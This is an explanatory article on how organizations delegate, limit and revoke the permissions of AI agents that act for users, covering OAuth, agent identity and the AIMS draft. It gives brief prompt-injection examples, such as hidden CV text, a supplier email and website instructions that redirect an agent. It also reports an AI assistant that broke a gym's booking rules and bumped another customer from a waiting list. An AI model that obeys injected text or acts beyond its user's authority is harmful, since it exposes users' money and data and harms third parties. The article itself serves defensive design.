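# Delegated permissions and lifecycle management for AI agents that act on a user's behalf

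## Background: accounts, tokens and three ways to give an agent access

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions through tools and services. People use agents to answer mail, book meetings, pay bills and write code. Most of this work happens inside accounts that belong to somebody, so the user (the person on whose behalf the agent acts) first has to give the agent access. Delegated permissions are the permissions a user passes to an agent. Lifecycle management means setting up those permissions, keeping them current as jobs and tasks change, and removing them at the end. Companies have managed access for staff and ordinary software for decades, and many of the methods used for agents come from that work.

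### What happens when an agent acts

Suppose a user asks an agent to find half an hour next week for a call with a supplier. The agent program sends the request to the language model along with a description of the available tools, perhaps one that reads a calendar and one that sends invitations. The model replies with the name of a tool and the details to fill in. The program calls the calendar service, receives the week's appointments and passes them to the model. The model may then name another tool, and the cycle repeats until there is a result to show the user. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe this cycle in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and stress that an agent may fetch tools and data for the model many times within one task.

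The model can act on the calendar only through requests that the agent program sends to the calendar service, which can refuse them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, therefore treats an agent as one more client application, subject to the same checks as any other. An agent differs from other applications in the instructions it receives. A click on "delete" clearly records what a person wanted, but when a user forwards an email thread with "can you sort this out?" on top, the agent has to work out how much the user has authorized. Permissions at the service limit what the agent can do even if the model misreads that message.

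They also don't depend on the model ignoring what strangers write. Prompt injection happens when an agent follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction. For example, hidden words in a CV might tell a recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate. This works because language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C thinks developers may never fully prevent it and advises them to assume that an attacker could use any tool the agent can use.

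### Accounts, credentials and tokens

An account is a service's record of a person or program, along with whatever the service holds for them, such as messages, files or a balance. A credential, such as a password or a cryptographic key, proves a claim to the account. A right is permission to perform one kind of action on one resource, such as reading the messages in one mailbox.

Microsoft's *Acquire authorization to access resources* defines authentication as proving that a claimed identity is accurate, and authorization as granting an authenticated party permission to do something. A bank customer who signs in correctly has been authenticated, but she may still not be authorized to move money out of her employer's account. Agents complicate this because there are two parties to authenticate. South points out that the service needs to know that the agent software is what it claims to be,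 and that a real user has signed in and meant to grant these particular permissions.

Many services keep passwords out of ordinary requests. A separate system, the authorization server, checks who is asking and issues an access token, a short-lived digital pass that the service accepts as proof of permission. Each token carries one or more scopes, which are named bundles of rights such as "read mail". Each service defines its own scopes. At Microsoft, for instance, an application with `Calendars.Read` can read a user's calendar, and one with `Calendars.ReadWrite` can also change it.

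Most of this vocabulary comes from OAuth, the main standard for giving applications limited access to accounts. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the draft of its next version, explains that access tokens are short-lived to limit the harm if one leaks. Because the agent therefore keeps needing new access tokens, it may also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used to obtain them without asking the user again. The agent presents the refresh token only to the authorization server, never to the mail or calendar service.

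### Sharing the user's password or local account

The quickest way to let an agent in is to give it the user's own password. To the service, this looks like an ordinary sign-in by the user, and its log records everything the agent does under the user's name. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for swapping one token for another, calls this kind of access impersonation, because the service can't tell the agent from the user. In delegation, by contrast, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can tell that it is acting for someone else. The standard also allows a token that lets a program impersonate a user only once, but even then the service has no record of who really acted.

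*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the version of OAuth still in force, lists the problems with giving a password to an outside application, which also apply to AI agents. The application has to store the password, typically in readable form. It can reach far more of the account than it needs, and the user can't limit how long access lasts. A break-in at any one application exposes the password and all the data it protects. The only way to withdraw access is to change the password, which shuts out every other application that relied on it. Hardt and colleagues (2026) repeat the list and add that people reuse passwords, so a leak at one service can expose accounts at others.

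As an exception, the 2012 standard allowed an application to take the user's password once and exchange it for a token, if the user highly trusted the application and no better method was available. The 2.1 draft no longer includes this option.

An agent on the user's computer can end up in the same position without anyone typing in a password. Someone installs it to write code or build spreadsheets and runs it under their own operating-system account, so it can open the same files and run the same commands as they can. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, counts this as both impersonation and overly broad access. This setup also makes it hard for an employer to keep a central list of its agents, and it encourages people to leave credentials in local files. Stopping the program ends the agent's access, though a careful user would also replace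 any credentials it could have copied. Fisher and Galluzzo expect local agents to persist anyway, and recommend running them in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent can reach.

Agents that operate a web browser raise a similar difficulty. They click and type on pages where the user has already signed in, so they bypass the checks that services apply to applications. South says their actions are nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's.

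Another way to give an agent access is a long-lived key. An API key is a string that a service issues so that a program can call it, often with no expiry date. NIST objects that such a key does not prove who is using it and usually gives access to everything the service offers to programs. A long-lived bearer token may at least carry scopes, but it works for anyone who presents it, including a thief. Both kinds of credential turn up unprotected in configuration files and logs, and agents create more places for them to leak by passing them from tool to tool.

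People keep sharing credentials with agents, despite decades of warnings from security staff, mostly because it is fast. NIST describes companies under pressure to show a return on their AI spending, and a long-lived key is often the quickest way to a working demonstration. Security also came later in the Model Context Protocol, a widely adopted standard for connecting models to tools. According to South, its first design had no authentication, and its developers added it after feedback from the community. Fisher and Galluzzo draw on public comments and conversations with the industry and give no counts, so their description of credential sharing as "common" reflects practitioners' judgment rather than a measurement. It is plausible, given how little effort sharing takes. They suspect that consumers will keep sharing passwords until the secure option is also the easy one.

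Letting an agent use its user's password weakens non-repudiation, which is the ability to show afterwards that a particular party took an action, so that the party cannot credibly deny it. Suppose a bank's log shows that a customer signed in and transferred money, but she says her agent did it without her knowledge. If the agent used her password, the log cannot show which of them made the transfer, so she cannot use it to clear herself even if she is telling the truth. NIST specifically names financial transactions and health records as areas that need non-repudiation. Companies that serve consumers are in the weakest position, because they do not control the agents that access their services and may not be able to tell an agent from a person.

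### Giving the software permissions of its own

An organization can avoid impersonation by giving the software its own account and its own rights, called application permissions, which it holds independently of any signed-in user. Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access* gives the example of Alice, who wants her team to get an email whenever a new document is added to a reporting folder. Her script runs on a schedule with nobody signed in, so the mail system checks only whether an administrator has given the script the `Mail.Send` permission. With that permission, the script can send from Alice's mailbox or a dedicated one, but it can also send as any other user in the organization unless an administrator separately restricts it to particular mailboxes.

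The same permission can grant very different access depending on whether an application uses it on behalf of a user or holds it as an application permission. In an example from Microsoft, an application with `Files.Read.All` on behalf of a user, Tom, can read only the files that Tom can already open. An application that holds `Files.Read.All` as an application permission can read every file in the organization. For that reason, only administrators can approve application permissions, and people with personal accounts such as Outlook.com cannot approve them at all. Microsoft recommends application permissions for jobs like backup, which run unattended across many people's data, and as an alternative to storing a user's password and having the program sign in as that user. It warns against them wherever a user would normally sign in to manage their own resources, which seems to rule them out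 for an agent that manages one person's inbox.

With an application permission, the service receives the software's identity but not a user's. Microsoft's request log for administrators has separate columns for the application, the user, the scopes and the roles (its name for application permissions), but when software acts purely as itself, there is no signed-in user to record. The log therefore shows which program acted but not for whom, which is the reverse of the problem with a shared password. If one agent serves forty employees this way and sends a message it should not have sent, an investigator has to search the agent's own records, if it kept any, to learn whose request led to the message. If an administrator removes the permission, all forty employees lose the agent at once.

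### Delegating limited access through OAuth

OAuth lets a user approve access without sharing a password with the agent. The user signs in directly with the authorization server and approves particular scopes, and the agent receives a token limited to those scopes. In 2012, Hardt illustrated this with a printing service that fetches a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. The draft by Hardt and colleagues uses a financial management service that reads a customer's transaction history at her bank, which is closer to what people now want from agents.

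When the agent calls a service, its token represents a permission that a particular user gave to a particular application. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* describes checking both the user's and the application's permissions. An application with permission to read Alice's files can open a document in her storage, but not one in a colleague's storage that she has no right to see. OAuth covers only authorization, so verifying the user's identity requires a companion standard such as OpenID Connect.

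The log can then record both the application and the user. Google's *OAuth Token Audit Activity Events* documents the message that administrators see, which names the application, the method it called and the person "on behalf of" whom it made the call. Other entries record when a user authorized an application, for which scopes, and when the user revoked that authorization. An investigator can use these entries to establish what the agent did and whether it had permission at the time.

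South nevertheless complained in 2025 that logs often make an agent's calls look identical to the user's own. Both accounts can be true because using OAuth does not guarantee a token that names both parties, and Jones and colleagues leave it to the authorization server whether to issue one. Even a log that names the application may not show that it is an AI agent, or which of several agents made the call. Vendors have started to add this information. Microsoft now marks agents by type in its audit logs, and Google's *OAuth log events* lists a field for an agent's ID, name and product, although the product entry so far works only for agents built with one Google tool. These labels are useful only if each agent has its own identifier.

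The biggest advantage of delegation over a shared password is that the user can revoke one agent's access without changing the password or affecting other applications. The authorization server can then cancel the agent's refresh token, so the agent cannot get new access tokens. An access token that the agent already holds may keep working until it expires, which is another reason to keep its lifetime short.

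Delegated access can still be broad. NIST notes that moving to modern protocols does not by itself fix overly broad permissions, and a user tired of approval requests may approve far more access than the task needs.

The usual advice on choosing between delegated and application permissions also fits personal agents poorly. Microsoft calls delegated access a poor choice for jobs that must run with nobody signed in, which includes an agent that sorts mail overnight. But that agent accesses only one person's mail, and Microsoft's guidance requires delegated access for that. In practice, a refresh token resolves this conflict by letting the agent keep using the user's delegated permissions while the user is signed out. This also makes the refresh token the credential a thief would most want to steal.

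## The rule that an agent's rights stay within its user's

A refresh token can keep an agent running for months. In that time its user may change jobs, lose access to a folder or leave the company, and the agent should never be able to do something on her behalf that she could not do herself. Three lists of rights at a given moment t make this precise:

- U(t) is what the user may do.
- G(t) is the grant, meaning the rights that the user or an administrator has delegated to the agent.
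- P(t) is what the organization allows this agent to do, whoever it acts for.

The agent's effective rights, E(t), are the ones that appear on all three lists:

E(t) = U(t) ∩ G(t) ∩ P(t)

The sign ∩, for intersection, means that only rights found in every list are kept. Every right in E(t) is therefore also in U(t), written E(t) ⊆ U(t). The grant and the organization's policy can reduce the agent's rights, but neither can extend them beyond the user's.

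Microsoft's delegated access follows this rule by checking both the user's and the application's permissions. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* calls the overlap between the two the "effective permission". Its *Configure permission for an application* tells developers that an app "can never have more privileges than the signed-in user". Microsoft also blocks some high-risk permissions for all agents and rejects any request that includes one.

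### Ana's agent

Ana is a finance analyst. Her agent answers routine mail, arranges her meetings and pays small invoices. The table shows E(t) for some of the rights involved.

| Right | Ana has it (U) | She granted it (G) | Company allows it (P) | Agent can use it (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Ana's mail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send mail from Ana's address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permanently delete Ana's mail | Yes | No | Yes | No |
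| Change Ana's calendar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open the budget file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open the payroll file | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share the budget file | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pay a supplier's invoice | Up to €2,000 | Up to €500 | Up to €1,000 | Up to €500 |

In the payroll row, Ana has granted access she doesn't have. She approved a scope for reading files that names no particular file, so it nominally covers payroll. The file service still refuses the agent, just as it would refuse Ana. For payments, the lists set different limits, and the lowest one applies.

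On 1 June Ana moves to a planning job, and the company removes her right to pay invoices but doesn't change the grant or the policy. U(t) no longer includes payments, so E(t) doesn't either. When the agent tries to pay a €180 electricity bill that afternoon, the payment service rejects the payment. The other rows stay the same. The grant still includes payments up to €500, so if Ana gets her old right back in August to cover for a colleague, the agent gets it back too, without anyone having decided that it should.

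The formula also depends on services enforcing U(t) correctly. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber security and intelligence agency, drew attention to a press report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes outside the permitted timeframe and removed another customer from a waiting list. If the booking system would have accepted the same requests from any customer, the assistant stayed within the rights the software enforced but broke the gym's rules. In that case, comparing the assistant's rights with the customer's would not have caught the problem, and the gym has to fix its booking system.

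### Copying rights and checking them

Suppose the company had instead worked out E(t) once, when Ana set up the agent in March, and stored the result as the agent's own rights. In June the agent could still pay invoices of up to €500, and Ana, who can no longer pay them herself, could ask the agent to do it. The agent would have the rights U(t₀) ∩ G(t₀) ∩ P(t₀), where t₀ is the day of the setup. Those were within Ana's rights in March, but they don't change when hers do. To preserve the rule, the service has to check the three lists each time the agent makes a request.

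Rights are easy to copy by accident. An administrator may put the agent's account in the same groups as its user, or a program may store an "allow" decision to save time. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies, describes a customer-support agent that keeps relying on such stored decisions. An attacker who has compromised the agent's scheduling component can then use account-management functions that should need a fresh check every time.

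Rights can also depend on circumstances that change within a day. In an example from *Overlaying Governance* (2026), an employee lets an email agent read her mailbox only while it operates inside the company network. A copy of that right made at the office would still work outside the network. The paper therefore treats delegation as something the access system evaluates continuously while the agent runs.

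Even with frequent checks, an agent may keep a right for a while after its user loses it, because an access token can carry a record of rights from when it was issued. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) also points out that withdrawing read access does not recall information that has already got out. If Ana loses access to the budget file, her agent may still have last week's figures in its notes.

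Official guidance so far covers the rule only in part. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published for companies by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) in January 2026, includes a "rule of thumb" that users should not be able to give an agent greater permissions than their own. This limits only what a user can grant at the time, so a system that copied Ana's rights in March would comply. In the May revision, IMDA gave the rule its own heading and recommended limiting authorizations to a set time or session, which at least reduces how long an outdated copy remains valid. Neither version recommends checking the agent's permissions against the user's rights at each use. Both also let an agent have predefined permissions for its role, and the rule of thumb does not cover permissions that come from no particular user.

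The joint guidance has the opposite gap, because it lacks a general rule that an agent acting for someone must stay within that person's rights. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced the guidance on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Some of its examples imply the rule, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user making the request. The agencies want a central system to verify authorization for every request, and they tell organizations to limit an agent to the minimum its task needs. But an organization could check every request and still compare it only with the agent's own rights.

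### One agent, several people

Ana's colleague Ben runs payroll, and Carl is an intern. All three can open the budget file. Ana can also open the supplier ledger, and Ben the payroll file. Suppose they share one agent, and the IT department creates a single account for it. To be useful to everyone, the account needs the union of the team's rights, which gives it access to all three files. Carl can now ask the agent what Ana earns, and the file service will return the payroll file because the agent's account is allowed to open it.

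To follow the rule, the service has to identify the user behind each request and apply that user's U(t). The shared agent needs a separate grant from each user, and it has to use Carl's when Carl asks. It also needs a separate memory for each user, or something it read for Ben may appear in an answer to Carl. IMDA acknowledges that current systems typically assume a single individual behind each sign-in and struggle with agents that serve several people with different permissions. If the agent uses a shared API key, the service cannot tell Carl's request from Ben's. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures in which 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat them as identities in their own right.

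An application permission creates the same problem on a larger scale, because U(t) drops out of the formula and an agent answering an intern's question can reach any file in the organization. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs security patches and can write to any part of a computer's file system. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to. Developers can make an agent check the user's rights before each call, but then the agent stays within those rights only if every team implements the check correctly.

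Another problem arises when several people read the agent's answer. Ana asks her agent to post a cost summary in a chat channel that Carl also reads. The agent uses the supplier ledger, which Ana may open but Carl may not. Ana has the right to read the ledger and to post in the channel, yet the summary shows Carl what is in the ledger. To prevent this, the agent should use only sources that every reader can open, which is the intersection of the readers' rights. In this case, only the budget file qualifies. Wei and Xiong suggest counting "data disclosed and to whom" as part of an agent's authority, which would bring such cases under the rule. Ana may have good reason to tell Carl something from the ledger, but that should be her decision. Checking the current readers' rights also doesn't account for someone who joins the channel next month and scrolls back to the summary.

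### Rights that create other rights

Ana can share the budget file with any account in the company, including her agent's. If the company let agents share files, her agent could use this right to give its own account access. That step would be within E(t), but if Ana later lost access to the file, the agent would still have access under its own name, which would break the rule.

The simplest protection is to leave such rights out of P(t), as Ana's company does. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise organizations to stop agents from modifying their own privileges. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "meta-permissions", which separate control over the rights a party may pass on from control over the rights it may use. The proposal mainly concerns agents that delegate to other agents, but Ana could use the same distinction to let her agent edit the budget file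 without letting it decide who else can edit it.

### The confused deputy

Carl's question about Ana's salary is a new form of a problem that *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) described with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics in a file there called STAT, so it had permission from Tymshare to write to files in SYSX. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer specified BILL, the file in SYSX that held Tymshare's billing records. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the records.

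Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources. It was supposed to use its own permission for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which permission to use for each file. Banning output to SYSX would not have worked because some customers might legitimately write to files there, and banning the name BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose whose authority to use, and the request for BILL would have failed under the customer's authority. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection.

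The compiler was using what is called ambient authority. A program names an object and an action, and the system checks whether that program may perform the action, regardless of who prompted the request. Most software works like this, including an agent that attaches the same access token to everything it sends. Ana's agent uses her token whether it is following her instructions or a sentence in a supplier's email. Wei and Xiong describe the words "also copy Bob" in a document as data attempting to act as authority.

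So an agent can still be a confused deputy when E(t) stays within U(t). The rule stops Carl from using an agent to exercise rights that it has and he lacks, but it does not stop a stranger from exercising Ana's rights through her agent.

### Capabilities and access lists

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and authorizes its holder to use it. The compiler would have one capability for the statistics file, and each customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for that file to give the compiler, and typing the file's name would not authorize the compiler to write to it.

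For Ana's agent, this could mean a separate permission for each invoice, fixed to one amount and one bank account, instead of a general right to pay up to €500. If a fraudulent email gives new bank details, a payment to that account fails even if the agent attempts it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) covers a similar design called SUDP. The user approves a standardized description of one operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out only the operation that matches.

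Most organizations instead control access by identity, with a list for each resource of who may use it. Changes are easy to make because once an administrator takes Ana off the payments list, the next check fails for both her and her agent. A capability that she handed over in May would by default still work in June, which is the copying problem again. Designers can hand out a reference to an intermediary that they can switch off later, but somebody has to switch it off when Ana changes jobs. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, by Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, also raises the concern that capabilities may spread when holders can pass them on, since the service never checks whether the new holder is a suitable delegate.

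Hardy was skeptical of mixing the two approaches, having seen systems where the combined disadvantages outweighed the benefits. But a mixture looks hard to avoid for agents, because the live check of Ana's rights catches her job change, while an approval for one specific payment catches the false bank details.

### A logic of acting for someone

Abadi and colleagues, who published their calculus in 1993, worked out formally what a service can conclude when a program makes a request for a user. They call any party that can make a request a principal, whether it is a person, a machine or a program. If agent B tells the payment service that Ana, A, wants an invoice paid, the request comes from "B quoting A", written B|A. Any program can quote anyone, so this alone is no evidence that Ana agreed. If she has signed a certificate making B her delegate, the request comes from a stronger principal,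 "B for A". They define it with an imaginary delegation server, D, that vouches for genuine delegations:

B for A = (B ∧ D)|A

In words, B and D both state that A makes the request, though D need not exist. With her certificate, Ana in effect promises that whenever B quotes her, D does too, and the service bases its reasoning on that promise.

The service then looks for a matching entry on the access list for that action. Under the practical algorithm in the paper, an entry for A does not match a request from "B for A", so an agent doesn't get access just because its user is on the list. An entry for "B for A" doesn't admit A on her own either. The calculus therefore allows a delegate to have rights that its user lacks. For example, a file server might let a machine read a program that the user may only run, if the machine is trusted not to show it to her. The same server might refuse a machine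 known to be malicious, even when a legitimate user is logged on to it. Abadi and colleagues conclude that the meaning of delegation is "a matter of policy or convention".

The rule that E(t) ⊆ U(t) is one such policy, and an administrator can express it in their notation. Suppose that the members of a group called Payables may pay invoices. The access list for payments has an entry for Payables and a second one for agents:

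ApprovedAgents for (Payables as InvoiceClerk)

"As InvoiceClerk" is a role, which a principal adopts to act with fewer powers than usual. A request from Ana's agent matches the second entry only if the company has approved the agent (P), Ana belongs to Payables (U) and she has delegated to the agent in the role of invoice clerk (G). Once she leaves the group, her agent's requests stop matching. The first entry ensures that Ana herself may do anything the agent may do for her. The logic leaves out timestamps and lifetimes, so it cannot express how recently the service confirmed her membership.

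### Users have more rights than a task needs

A critic could accept all of this and still find the rule too weak, because it lets an agent hold rights that its task doesn't need. To arrange a call with a supplier, the agent needs access to Ana's calendar and the right to send one invitation, but it can also read her whole mailbox and pay invoices. If an injected instruction takes over the agent, the attacker can use every right in E(t) without exceeding Ana's own. Hardy saw a similar danger in the access-list systems of his day, where a program received the authority of whoever ran it. Trojan horses, harmful programs that look useful, depended on that.

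The usual answer is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the rights its task requires. U(t) sets the outer limit, and least privilege is a reason to make G(t) and P(t) much smaller. For instance, Microsoft tells developers not to request permission to manage a user's email if their code doesn't use it. With ordinary software, someone can read the code to check whether it uses a permission.

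An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so reading its code beforehand does not show which steps it will take. Wei and Xiong compare two ways an agent might write the same report. It could work from approved records on a local machine, or it could send those records to an outside analysis service. Permissions that exactly fit the second plan would still be excessive, because the first plan produces the report without disclosing anything. They also describe how a user's narrow intention can go unenforced. A user wants to send one summary to one person, but the agent receives a credential for sending mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. They propose authorizing effects for one task at a time, such as which data may reach whom and how much money the agent may spend. They have not yet measured how this performs in deployed systems.

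If an attacker takes control of Ana's agent, the rule limits the damage to what Ana can reach, though it does little for Ana herself, as the objection says. An attacker who took over the team's shared agent would also get Ben's payroll file.

### Agents that need more than their user

The rule can also seem too strict. Tymshare's customers were not supposed to write to the statistics file, but the compiler needed to. If the operating system had allowed only what both the customer and the compiler could do, the billing records would have survived, but the compiler could no longer have recorded its statistics. Agents can face the same problem. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, uses an agent to handle its own IT requests. Password resets, access requests and status inquiries make up 60% of the tickets, and the agent handles these without an engineer. An employee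 who has locked herself out can't set a new password in the system, so she needs an agent that can arrange it.

An organization can usually keep the rule here by defining the right more carefully. Ana may not edit the password database, but she may ask for a reset of her own password after proving who she is. A small reset service can hold the permission to edit the database and accept only that request, so the agent needs no permission that Ana lacks. Similarly, a calendar service can report when Ben is free without revealing his appointments. The extra authority then belongs to ordinary code with one fixed job, and the model that reads strangers' email never has it. An agent may still need a few rights of its own, such as permission to write to its activity log. Hardy's story is a reason to keep these separate from the user's rights, so that the agent never applies them to a file that a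 user or an email has named.

This approach fails when the model has to read something that its user is not allowed to read. For example, a junior manager might ask a recruitment agent whether an offer fits the company's confidential salary bands. The agent has to read the bands to answer, so E(t) is no longer within U(t), and the company is relying on a language model to withhold them from the person giving it instructions. Developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, so this is unwise for any valuable information. If the company does it anyway, it can put a simple program between the agent and the manager that lets through only "in range" or "out of range", and limit how many offers she can test.

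## Giving the agent an identity of its own

A service can apply the company's limits on an agent, P(t), only if it can tell which agent sent the request. A password borrowed from Ana or a key shared by a whole team doesn't identify the agent. The agent needs an identifier, which is a name no other agent has, and a credential that proves the name is its own. NIST wants every agent to have both, and wants them tied to the identity of the user or system that operates the agent.

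### What the identifier refers to

People use "the same agent" for several different things, and Otsuka and colleagues separate four types of identity:

- The model is the trained language model itself. It stays the same until its developer retrains it, and thousands of unrelated agents may use it.
- The agent is one configuration of a model, with its own instructions, tools and credentials.
- The workload is a running copy of the software on a particular machine. One configured agent may run as thousands of workloads at once.
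- The delegated identity is what a person or organization has authorized the software to do, usually recorded in a token. A model, an agent or a workload can carry one.

Confusing an agent with the model it runs on can cost money. Suppose Ana's company tests a model for invoice work and likes the results. It means to approve one configured agent, but it sets its payment service to accept any agent that runs on that model. Ben then builds an agent on the same model to collect salary surveys from public websites. Ben can make payments because he runs payroll, and he approves a broad scope when he sets the agent up. The payment service accepts his agent too, so a hidden instruction on one of those websites could make the agent move company money.

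The reverse mistake is to treat the identity of the running process as proof of its configuration. If someone edits the instructions of Ana's agent so that it stops asking her before it pays, the same program still runs on the same machine and can prove its workload identity. Otsuka and colleagues describe this as authenticating the container and not the content.

Delegated identity causes problems when a service uses it to identify the agent itself. If Ana has one agent for mail and another for travel, and the log records only "authorized by Ana", nobody can tell which agent sent a strange message, so she would have to stop both.

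### The AIMS draft, layer by layer

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a conceptual model for identifying agents with standards that mostly exist already. The paper's six authors, who work for security, cloud and AI companies including AWS, Okta and OpenAI, wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which also develops OAuth. The paper defines an agent as a workload that repeatedly interacts with a language model and with tools, so that companies can identify it the way they identify their other running software. AIMS has layers, each relying on the ones below it, and a company could build it from several products.

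The lowest layer is the identifier. Every agent gets exactly one, and it stays the same for as long as that identity exists. The authors use the format of an IETF working group called Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE). Many companies already use one version of this format, from the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE). A SPIFFE identifier for Ana's agent might look like this:

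`spiffe://company.example/agents/ana-finance`

The part after the two slashes, `company.example`, is the trust domain, the set of systems that rely on the same identity issuer. The rest identifies one agent in that domain. Policies and logs refer to the whole string, so if the string changed in May, an investigator couldn't easily connect a payment in June with the approval Ana gave in March.

Anyone who reads a log can copy an agent's identifier, so the next layer is a credential bound to a cryptographic key. The agent holds a private key, and the issuer signs a short document that links the matching public key to the agent's identifier. The document can be a certificate, like those websites use, or a signed token. When the agent contacts the payment service, it signs with the private key, and the service can check the signature against the document. Someone who copies the document from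 a log can't produce that signature without the private key.

Kasselman and colleagues also accept a SPIFFE bearer token, which lacks this protection, so a thief could use it until it expires. They recommend short lifetimes for all credentials and require an expiry time, but set no maximum. Keeping private keys in special hardware makes them harder to copy, but this is optional.

### Issuing a credential without a stored secret

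Before the issuer signs a credential, it has to establish that the process requesting it is Ana's agent. SPIRE, the reference software for SPIFFE, does this by examining the process, which avoids giving the agent a password that would also need protecting. Otsuka and colleagues explain that SPIRE runs a small program on each machine, which can look up the operating-system account the process runs under, the fingerprint of its software package and details of the cloud machine. SPIRE compares these with values that an administrator registered for the identifier. If another program on the same machine requests the credential of Ana's agent, SPIRE refuses because the program's details don't match.

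Kasselman and colleagues call such checks posture assessment. They leave the choice of checks to each organization and suggest using several independent ones where the risk is high. The results can determine whether the agent gets a credential and how long the credential lasts.

The issuer repeats the assessment each time the agent renews its credential. Suppose Ana's agent gets a one-hour credential at 11:30 and someone tampers with the agent's software at noon. The agent can use the credential until 12:30, but renewal then fails if the company checks the software's fingerprint. If credentials expire soon enough, a company depends less on revoking each one explicitly.

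### Keeping credentials away from the model

AIMS also forbids giving the language model access to the agent's credentials or to those needed for its tools. The agent program adds the credential when it sends the request, so the model doesn't need it. If a supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to reply with any access tokens, the model has none to reveal.

The email could still cause the model to request a payment, and the agent program would attach a valid credential to the request. The rule therefore prevents theft of the credential but does not solve the confused deputy problem. The rule is also hard to follow on a personal computer, where a model that can open any file can read the keys stored there, even if the agent program handles its own keys carefully.

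Some companies keep credentials away from the agent program as well. In the "token vault" designs that Otsuka and colleagues survey, a separate system stores the credential and gives the agent a reference to it. The agent presents the reference, and the vault either makes the call itself or returns a short-lived token for that one call. A stolen copy of the agent's memory would contain no lasting credential, and an administrator can cut off access by cancelling the reference.

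### Proving identity on each request

The agent can prove its identity for a whole connection, for a single request, or for both. In mutual TLS, an extension of the encryption that protects websites, both ends of the connection present certificates. This works well when Ana's agent connects directly to the payment service. But large companies often place a gateway in between, which ends the agent's connection and opens a new one. The payment service then receives the gateway's certificate and can't tell from it which agent made the request.

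For that situation, Kasselman and colleagues use signatures sent with the request. In one option, the agent signs the request's address and a digest of its content, among other parts. If a compromised gateway changed €180 to €1,800, the signature would no longer match. An attacker could still resend the signed request unchanged, so the service also has to check for repeats and reject old requests.

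AIMS uses OAuth for authorization. The access token identifies both the agent and the user, and AIMS requires services to use both identifiers when deciding whether to allow a request. The payment service can then look up Ana's rights and the company's limits on this particular agent. The agent obtains the token by authenticating with its own short-lived credential, whereas many applications today use a fixed secret.

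The layer above covers monitoring. Each log entry must record at least the agent, the user if there is one, the resource, the requested action, the decision and the time. It must also record the result of any posture assessment that affected the decision, and any revocation with its cause. Any tampering with the logs must be detectable. The top layers are the organization's policy and its checks on whether the system follows that policy. AIMS leaves the content of both to each organization, so it doesn't help decide whether Ana's agent should be able to pay €500 or €5,000.

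### Adoption by the IETF

The WIMSE group heard a presentation of the draft at an online meeting in June 2026. According to the minutes, IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Yaron Sheffer wanted the group to take it on but thought it read like a "shopping list of standards". He couldn't tell whether the WIMSE methods were enough by themselves or needed OAuth for critical steps, such as calling a tool at another company.

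Participants raised a more basic objection at the IETF meeting in July. One opposed adopting the draft at that stage because he thought it conflated definitions, and another asked whether the draft could separate agents from workloads. A third doubted that all agents are workloads, giving the example of an agent that has only a client ID and a secret. The distinction affects what the identifier means. If a platform runs forty customers' agents inside one process, no one can tell them apart by examining the process.

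Most of those who spoke supported the work, and WIMSE has since adopted it. The IETF's record, last updated on 9 September, lists the draft by Kasselman and colleagues as replaced by the group document draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The details above follow version 03, dated 6 July, the last under the old name. AIMS is not a standard, and the working group now controls the text and can still change any of these requirements.

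### Platforms that host many agents

On some platforms, any employee can create an agent for a chat channel or a software project, but that employee usually has no authority to register it with the outside services it will use. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an August draft that builds on AIMS, explains that customers therefore end up with one credential for all their agents, and the outside service can't distinguish one agent's actions from another's.

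Carleton wants the platform to vouch for each agent. Suppose Ana's company wants its agents to reach an outside document service. An administrator sets up the service once to accept statements that the platform signs for the company. When a new agent needs access, the platform signs a statement containing the agent's identifier and properties such as its group and role. The document service's authorization server checks the signature and issues an access token. The service uses its own table to map properties to permissions, so being in the "finance" group gives an agent no permissions unless an administrator has added a rule for that group. In Carleton's sample, the signed statement expires after five minutes.

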